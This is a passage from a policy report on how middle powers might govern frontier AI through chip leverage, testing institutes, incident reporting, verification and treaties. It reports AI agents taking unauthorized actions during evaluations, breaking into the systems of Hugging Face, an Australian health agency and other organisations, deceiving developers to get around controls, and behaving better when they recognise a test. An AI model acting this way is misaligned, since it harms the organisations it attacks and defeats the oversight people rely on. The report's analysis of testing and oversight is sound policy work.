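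A reader raised much the same problem with Alex Amadori, who co-wrote the proposal, pointing out that the United States could put pressure on each member separately and make early defection attractive. Amadori called this a good point that there had not been time to address in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but added that the plan ultimately needs governments that are deeply convinced of the danger. A trade deal would be unlikely to sway a government that expected superintelligence to end its country's independence.

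His answer is reasonable if governments hold that belief, but Japan and India, which did not even sign the September call, show little evidence of holding it. Heavy penalties would also make governments more afraid to join, since their allies would punish them if a later election changed their policy.

The same reader objected that American or Chinese leaders who believed superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous economic losses to get it first. Amadori replied that this was why the plan included the more extreme measures, and that economic pressure might at least slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared a military deterrent. Preparing a military deterrent would take the coalition far beyond enforcing a rule about test results. A smaller version of the plan that demanded less would be less dangerous for its members, but it would still reward whichever supplier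 resumed deliveries first.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Most of the countries that hold these chokepoints have joined Pax Silica, a coalition led by the United States. The Trump administration launched it in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to models. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, while Brookings counts 24 signatories including the EU, which joined in June 2026 after initial opposition from France. Bean also notes the criticism that the group is non-binding and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

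On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a "shared endeavor". It repeatedly uses the term "super intelligence", which, according to a footnote, means artificial intelligence for some participants.

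Anews cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. Three of the original signatories, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, also endorsed the September call, based on the list of endorsers in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The list of Pax Silica members below comes from The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), except for Taiwan, which Bean includes.

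| Government | Main leverage | September call | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Yes | Yes | No; expected later |
| Taiwan | Chip manufacture and packaging | No | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Materials and equipment | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Data-centre sites and capital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
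| Singapore | Capital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Minerals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Norway | Data-centre sites and capital | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three governments that signed both texts hosts producers of the machines, chips or memory that a frontier developer would struggle to replace. Of the four governments that do, only the Netherlands endorsed the September call. Taiwan's absence means little, since it is not a UN member and few governments recognise it as a state.

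### Could Pax Silica carry safety conditions?

Pax Silica has the right members for a supply-side safety rule, and its founding text leaves some room for one. The *Pax Silica Declaration* recognises that trustworthy AI systems are essential to its signatories' security and prosperity. The group already coordinates export policy, so it could add a condition that advanced chips go only to developers that meet a common testing standard. Neither declaration prevents a member from passing its own safety law.

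The San Francisco Declaration doesn't require testing, disclosure or incident reporting, and it calls for coordinated efforts against "economic coercion" and supply-chain disruption. That language is probably aimed at China, but South Korea would be doing something very similar if it withheld memory chips from American companies until they published their test results.

The American government wants to use the group for other purposes. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, presented it at a Hudson Institute event as part of an effort to win the AI race and make American-led systems the global default. On 22 September, the day after the call for control launched, Trump told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

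Brookings also discusses a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August. In it, the department tells the 35 signatories of a related American statement that joining Pax Silica is incompatible with membership of "duplicative" initiatives whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target is a Chinese AI organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent testing scheme run by middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the letter had been sent.

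Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration less than two months after the September call, so Washington evidently did not make them choose between the two. That is only mildly encouraging, because the call requires very little of its signatories. A common rule that could delay an American model would be a much harder test of Washington's tolerance.

Security against theft is the most likely exception. The San Francisco Declaration already covers stolen technology, and one of its five proposed working groups would deal with AI security and resilience. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that an Emirati official discussed "end-to-end security" for models with the president of the security company CrowdStrike at the San Francisco meeting. The US government wants to keep model weights away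 from China, and companies' public record on protecting them is poor, so members could plausibly agree on a minimum standard and make access to chips conditional on meeting it. Another proposed group, on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", is a less promising place to raise mandatory tests. The participants discussed what all five groups could deliver within six months, by about May 2027.

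## Independent testing, incident reporting and verification

A foreign government that attaches safety conditions to chip supplies or market access can check a developer's compliance by testing the model, waiting for accident reports, or relying on outsiders to whom the developer has given access. All three methods depend to some degree on the developer's cooperation.

### What the UK AI Security Institute tests

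The United Kingdom set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Its staff examine whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, could break into computer systems or could escape its developer's control. They can test hacking ability, for example, by putting a model in a simulated network and recording how far it gets. They also try to get past the model's safeguards.

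In April 2026, AISI published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous for general release (Chatham House, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release (*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

Testing itself carries some risk. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 AISI recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unauthorized actions. They group these cases with OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of agents acting against real systems and people during tests. Any duty to report incidents should therefore cover government testers as well as companies.

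AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and no law requires a company to provide one. If a test finds a safety problem, AISI can tell the developer, warn ministers and publish a finding, but it can't delay the launch. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI and the company disagree about a model's safety.

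### Washington interrupts the access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1 with any organisation outside the United States. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, which is consistent with the stated policy if American agencies had tested it first.

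The request did not last long. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models. He credited several weeks of talks with the US government and developers, including a gathering that King Charles III hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) calls the change a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work.

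Narayan named only one of the models, Gemini 4 Argon, which comes from London-based Google DeepMind. Britain therefore needed less American goodwill to access it than to access any other frontier model. His announcement doesn't show that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

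Any plan that relies on AISI to test models for other middle powers has a serious weakness, because the US government could cut off the whole group by asking two companies to withhold access. A British law requiring access would help only if the companies feared losing the British market more than annoying the White House.

### The other institutes and their network

Mythos Preview showed which governments could get access to a restricted model. Anthropic gave the model to twelve partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than forty other organisations. The US government and AISI also got access. The EU said it had received an offer after talks, and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, was reportedly due for a briefing. Chatham House says the rest of the world was left out.

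These governments differ in testing capacity and legal powers as well as access. Britain's AISI has the staff and tools to run its own evaluations. The EU's AI Office has far stronger legal powers but hires outside specialists for some of its evaluation work. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France and Australia have bodies that can test released models, but none has a record of pre-release testing comparable to Britain's. Most other governments depend on results that developers or other countries' institutes choose to publish.

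The institutes have had their own network since November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

The members have run joint tests to check whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. In the first, on Meta's Llama 3.1, small differences in how each institute set up the test changed the scores. In a later exercise in ten languages, safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Another exercise, in 2025, tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

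These results matter for enforcement because a developer that fails a test in Seoul and passes it in London will dispute the test. But the first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so they are no evidence that the network can get access to unreleased ones. The network also has no power over its members or companies, and Chatham House describes it as a loose arrangement for sharing information, not designed for political action. Smaller institutes can at least borrow methods, since AISI has released its testing software and safety organisations in several countries use it.

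### Who should report an incident, and how soon

In several of the 2026 incidents, the victim or the public learned of the breach late, which makes them a good test of reporting rules. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests going back to April. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September.

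The developer is the obvious party to require reports from, because it has the agent's logs. A victim can report only what it notices, and the Australian agency had noticed nothing, so a rule that applied only to victims would have produced no report in that case.

Deciding which incidents are serious is harder. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that enters a health agency's server on its own and injures nobody would probably fall outside both definitions, so the 15-day reporting deadline would not apply.

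The EU's Code of Practice covers more kinds of harm and sets its deadlines by severity. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

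If a five-day rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August and would have been 24 days late. Under a fifteen-day rule, it would have been two weeks late. The company could have argued that the breach was not serious, since it found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. If the deadline starts only when the company learns of the incident, a developer can also be slow to look without missing it. OpenAI needed a week to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and some of Anthropic's cases were months old. The rule would have to require companies to monitor their agents' activity and keep the logs.

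A small incident can matter if its effects can't be reversed. A model that copies its weights to an outside server may not have hurt anyone yet, but nobody can reliably get the copy back. Schwab and colleagues, drawing on Gomez and colleagues' comparison of California and the EU, point out that neither system lets a regulator escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible.

### Getting a report across a border

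A report filed in Brussels goes to the AI Office, and one filed in California goes to the state's emergency services agency. Neither report is automatically passed on to the country whose server the agent entered. The September call asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and the Paris Call promises better reporting and early warning. Neither text defines a serious incident, sets a deadline or names an office to receive reports.

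Middle powers could fix some of this without the leading states. Each could name a contact point staffed around the clock, and all could accept the same reporting form. They could then require any developer selling in their markets to notify the affected country directly, with a short first notice followed by a fuller report. Even a shared list of addresses would improve on the public inbox OpenAI used for its Medicare warning. For crises, Chatham House suggests using the institutes' network to share information about threats and support rapid-response teams, with Switzerland, Singapore or the United Kingdom hosting confidential channels.

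The United Kingdom has come close to proposing a reporting law but has not committed to one. On 12 October Narayan said the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to deal with AI risks. The changes would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Covering near misses would go beyond the Californian and EU rules.

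However, the plan may not cover developers. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told IT Pro that reporting was still under consideration and might apply only to operators of essential services, the likely victims of incidents (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She also noted that the announcement had no timetable and gave regulators no new powers.

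The Commons committee went much further in its November report, calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and tests, and prohibit deployment (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). Keeping it separate from AISI seems sensible, because developers may share less with an institute that can also punish them. But the regulator would still have trouble pausing training runs outside the UK, such as one in Texas.

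The developer's home state can learn about incidents much more easily. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control (IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). That count may include minor events, but foreign governments have disclosed far fewer, which suggests they learn little through voluntary reports.

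### What outsiders can verify

Verification means independently checking a developer's or state's claims. Some checks need no permission, but others require the developer, or the state where it operates, to let inspectors in.

| Claim | Can outsiders check it without consent? |
|---|---|
| A safety framework exists, and the company has or has not changed it | Yes, by saving each version |
| A released model refuses dangerous requests | Mostly, by buying access; the company can close testers' accounts or alter the service |
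| An open-weight model lacks a dangerous ability | To a large extent, by running and modifying a copy, but only after release |
| A company operates a very large computing site | Usually, from satellite images, building permits and power connections |
| A training run stayed below a compute threshold | No; they need the developer's logs or access to the chips |
| An unreleased model passed its tests | No; they need the model |
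| A company restricts its internal use of a model | No; they need records and staff interviews |

Open-weight models, which most leading Chinese developers release, are the easiest for a foreign institute to study. AISI or its Japanese counterpart can download one, remove its safeguards and measure what it can do, without asking the Chinese government. With a closed American model, an institute sees only how the service answers. If the service refuses to help with a weapon, the tester may not know whether the refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

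Satellite images show how large a data centre is, and its cooling equipment and power supply give a rough idea of how many chips it could run. The images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, so inspectors would need information from inside the building.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect undeclared training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. The developer would have to show that each snapshot came from a declared run. If an undeclared run uses a fraction *f* of all the chips and inspectors examine *k* chips, the chance that at least one sampled chip belongs to the run is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

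Suppose a country has a million chips and a secret run uses 10,000 of them, or 1%. Inspecting 300 chips would catch the run about 95% of the time. If the run used 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. Large runs are therefore much easier to catch, which suits a rule about frontier models because training them takes large runs.

The arithmetic assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are, but they cannot sample undeclared, smuggled chips. The method also needs secure hardware and the consent of the state that hosts the data centre. A middle power could still develop and test the equipment on its own territory. Narayan suggested that Britain might use its experience in chip design to move into verification, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

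### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Governments cannot compel most of these checks from abroad, so developers' voluntary offers matter more. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit in September 2026 are supposed to have access similar to employees'. They would work inside the company for weeks or months, so they could follow a model's training and internal use as well as test the finished product.

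Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests shortly before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack in July, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't check a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than elsewhere. Apollo sells evaluations, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but the attack supports it fairly well.

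Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes they produce before answering. This trial showed that the companies could give an outsider access to unreleased models, at least when they trusted the outsider.

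Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed.

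Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks.

The choice of Accenture is harder to defend. Anthropic named the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture may well do careful work, but a foreign regulator would have good reason to give its report less weight than METR's.

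OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for models that try to undermine their developers' controls, and may publicly explain the limits of its access (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).

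The fourth assessor, Transluce, has published its terms in unusual detail. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, but cannot publish results about internal models. OpenAI approves the staff members, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment, will list the requests OpenAI refused, and will give the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

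Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's promise. That conclusion looks right based on Transluce's own account, though OpenAI intends to offer Transluce broader access in early 2027. It is too early to judge Transluce's work, which had not begun by the end of November.

Middle powers benefit only indirectly from these evaluations. They can read whatever the evaluators publish, but they can't choose the questions, and the most sensitive findings will go to the company's board. The EU could do better, because the Commission can send in experts of its choice. It might choose the same evaluators, since METR already works for the AI Office. METR's agreements with the developers could then limit what it may tell the Commission, and few other organisations have the necessary skills. Governments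 that want their own evaluators will have to train and pay them.

### Preparing verification before a treaty exists

States outside the group leading in a technology have prepared a verification system before. In 1976 Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, proposed that the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts on detecting nuclear tests. Governments had already banned tests in the atmosphere, but they disagreed about whether anyone could reliably detect an underground explosion and distinguish it from an earthquake.

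The seismologists worked out which measurements countries should exchange, in what format and how quickly, and how data centres should combine them, but they did not negotiate a ban. The group included experts from both the United States and the Soviet Union. It ran large trials of the system in 1984, 1991 and 1995, with stations in many countries, and corrected problems that had not been obvious on paper.

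Serious negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994, eighteen years after the group started work. The treaty opened for signature in 1996, and its monitoring network drew heavily on what the seismologists had built. The treaty has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but the network has detected every nuclear test North Korea has announced.

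The AI institutes could do the same kind of preparatory work now. They could agree on a test format, a form for incident reports and a procedure for inspecting chips, then try them out on released models and on data centres that members host. A government that later wanted an agreement would not have to start by arguing about whether compliance could be checked.

Seismologists, however, could work from abroad, because an underground explosion sends waves through the earth that a station in Sweden can record without the permission of the country that set it off. A training run sends out no comparable signal. Middle powers can prepare the methods by themselves, but to use them on an unreleased American or Chinese model, they would still need someone in those countries to give them access.

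## Treaties made without the leading states

Middle powers can prepare inspections, but they cannot require the United States or China to admit the inspectors. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent. China is a party to the convention. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, meaning rules that states consistently follow because they regard them as binding.

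Suppose Canada, Germany and Kenya agree by treaty that nobody may train a large model without outside tests. An American company could still train one in Texas without those tests, and the US government would not break any law by allowing it. The three governments could set conditions in their own markets, but they don't need a treaty to do that.

The exceptions to the need for consent are of little use here. A treaty rule can become customary law and bind states that haven't joined the treaty if states follow it widely, including the states it affects most, but a state that objects from the start can usually stay exempt. Donald Trump's rejection of global AI control at the UN would help the United States claim that exemption. The UN Security Council can also bind every member state, as it did in 2004 when it ordered them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, but the United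 States and China can each veto its decisions.

A treaty can still affect outsiders indirectly. It can stigmatize the conduct it bans, so that even governments and companies that never agreed to the ban avoid that conduct. It can restrict members' trade with countries that stay out. It can also stay open for a later government in Washington or Beijing to join, which would save that government years of negotiation.

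### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty relied mainly on stigma. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Canada led the negotiations outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any one country could have blocked an agreement. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it entered into force in March 1999. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined.

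Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines, and the campaigners who monitor the treaty now list about a dozen producers. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 3,500 in 2013, but rose above 6,000 in 2024 because of new wars.

The mine ban treaty's effect on the United States is harder to measure because American restraint began before the treaty existed. American forces have hardly used antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and the country stopped exporting them in 1992. In 1998 the Clinton administration said it would join the treaty by 2006 if it found suitable alternatives to the mines. The treaty was still open to new members in 2004, but the Bush administration dropped that aim. In November 2024 the United States agreed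 to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, where Russia had been laying them on a huge scale.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice of withdrawal in 2025. By February 2026 they had become the first countries to leave, and about 160 members remained. Ukraine said it was suspending its membership, which the treaty does not provide for. These governments decided that the stigma mattered less than being without a weapon Russia was using. Finland left eight months before its president helped launch the September call on frontier AI. Members of an AI treaty might face similar pressure if they thought they needed an untested model to defend their computer networks.

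### The nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer match for a treaty on frontier AI, because almost none of its members ever had nuclear weapons. A UN conference adopted it on 7 July 2017, and it took effect on 22 January 2021. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, as VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* summarises.

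The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to the Associated Press (*UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, WPXI). In 2018 the five recognised nuclear powers declared that the treaty would not bind them and did not contribute to customary law.

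No nuclear-armed state has given up a weapon because of the nuclear weapons ban treaty. More than 12,000 nuclear warheads remain, and the president of the UN General Assembly expects the total to grow (UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026)).

Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argues that the conference nevertheless affected the nuclear powers. WPXI reports that she cites two measures taken shortly before or during it. The United Kingdom opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France expanded its law on compensation for test victims. The timing fits her argument, but veterans had campaigned for decades, which could also explain the measures, and both deal with past tests rather than present arsenals. If stigma works the same way on AI, it may lead to compensation for victims sooner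 than to the withdrawal of a dangerous model.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for limits on trade with non-members. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other ozone-damaging chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. From 1990 members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members. They later banned imports of non-members' products that contained the chemicals, and exports of the chemicals to non-members. A country that met the limits without joining could ask to trade as if it were a member.

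The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, including every UN member state. Production and use of the chemicals it controls have fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040.

It is hard to say how much the trade measures contributed, because so few countries stayed out that members rarely had to apply them. South Korea, a major exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, and accounts of the protocol often give the trade measures as a reason. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The money probably mattered to them at least as much as the threat of losing trade.

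The United States supported the Montreal Protocol from the beginning. It had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, the Reagan administration pushed for international limits, and the Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0. The protocol could enter into force only after countries accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals had joined. Because the United States, western Europe and Japan were members, the membership also made most of the world's CFCs, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers as well as customers. In an AI treaty among middle powers, members would instead depend on outsiders for frontier models.

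Members also considered banning imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. In 1993 they concluded that this was not feasible. Customs officers would have the same trouble with goods designed with uncertified AI.

The practice of treating non-members that comply as members would be worth copying in an AI treaty. If the United States adopted equivalent tests in its own law, American developers could keep their access to members' markets without the country signing the treaty. That might suit an American government that accepted the tests but objected to the treaty.

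### How frontier AI compares

| | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Often; victims and deminers find the mines | Tests, yes; new warheads, only roughly | Yes, from air samples | A launch without published results, yes; internal training and use, no |
| How valuable is the banned activity? | Modest military value | Governments consider it vital to their survival | Useful, but a small part of most products' cost | Skipping tests saves months; training itself is worth billions |
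| Are there substitutes? | Partly, such as mines that a soldier sets off | None that nuclear states accept | Yes, within several years | A tested model can replace an untested one; nothing replaces a more capable model |
| Do companies want one common rule? | Makers had little influence | Contractors follow their governments | American makers preferred an international rule to a national one | Divided |

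CFCs were unusually easy to monitor. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, were rising, although production should have ended in 2010. Scientists then used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Two middle powers had helped expose a breach in a leading state without sending anyone there, and emissions fell again after the findings became public.

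The companies' position also mattered. American CFC makers feared that Congress would restrict them but not their foreign competitors, so in 1986 they endorsed international limits. DuPont, the largest maker, also expected to sell the substitutes. Some AI developers may have a similar interest in rules that bind their competitors, since Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its pledge to pause. But Meta refused to sign even the EU's voluntary code, and no developer has a substitute to sell if governments stop it from training larger models.

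How closely AI resembles these cases therefore depends on what the treaty demands. Requiring tests before release is more like replacing CFCs, since developers could still sell their products after some delay and expense. A halt to training is more like nuclear disarmament, because the leading states would have to give up what they regard as a strategic advantage.

### Red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that nobody may cross. It warns that some advanced AI systems have already behaved deceptively and harmfully while people are giving them more autonomy. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

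Whether a red line can be enforced without the leading states depends on where a breach would occur. Kenya can ban chatbots that pretend to be human and punish the companies that offer them to Kenyans. But if the red line is a model's ability to copy itself to other computers without permission, the model has to be tested before release, and only the developer's home state can require that test. The treaty banning nuclear weapons suggests that a red line without such a test could exist for years without changing what developers do.

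### A conditional safety treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and drafted the outline of their own. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for such agreements. Their treaty would let developers train models above a compute threshold only under these conditions:

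1. AI safety institutes or other public bodies test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings.
2. Accredited auditors check the developer's security and risk management.
3. Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much compute they use.
4. If an institute finds the risk unacceptable, the state concerned makes the developer pause.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. It lets the institutes set the compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found that other proposals set it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, mostly well below the thresholds in current law.

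They conclude that the treaty would be effective only if the United States and China joined. One reason is that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction. The British and Japanese institutes would then have to accept American results for American models. Middle powers could still apply the rules for cloud companies in their own territory, and Scholefield and colleagues list such rules among the measures governments could adopt soon.

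The pause is the hardest part to apply, because tests cannot yet show that a model is safe. The British institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not serve as certificates of safety. The review describes a disagreement about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti wants tests so convincing that failing them would justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove that a model is safe. If the evidence is unclear, training continues under Righetti's approach and stops under theirs. A treaty that did not specify which approach applies would produce a dispute the first time an institute ordered a pause.

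Another option in the review is a framework convention, in which states first agree on general aims and an institution, then later add protocols with specific duties. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who favour this approach, suggest listing the likely protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them. Ozone negotiators used a framework convention, adopting one with almost no limits in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol only two years later. The 1992 climate convention has also had several follow-up agreements, but global emissions are still far higher than they were in 1992.

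### MIRI's agreement between Washington and Beijing

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, go much further. They believe superintelligence built with current methods could lead to human extinction, and want to stop its development, perhaps for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban would cover every model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

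A compute limit weakens as training methods improve. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After three years, a developer would need 1/27 as much, so a limit of 10²⁴ would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²² to stop the same model. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods, and inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers.

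MIRI's researchers propose an agreement that the United States and China would run through an executive council. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. The researchers therefore want nearly every state to join, with chip export controls and sanctions against those that refuse.

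This resembles the Montreal Protocol in that the main producers are members and outsiders depend on them. Middle powers would have a smaller role, although the council could admit states with particular leverage over AI development, presumably including the Netherlands. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will does not exist and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. Middle powers could join in those early steps, but the agreement depends on two governments that show no sign of wanting it. Conjecture and ControlAI's plan to deter superintelligence would start without those two governments, but would then have to rely on economic and even military pressure.

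### The proposed agency and its atomic model

Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared the institution proposed in the September call to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

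The IAEA can inspect only what states have agreed to open. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras to check that none of it goes into weapons. Many of these states have also signed an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer, and the agency does not inspect their weapons.

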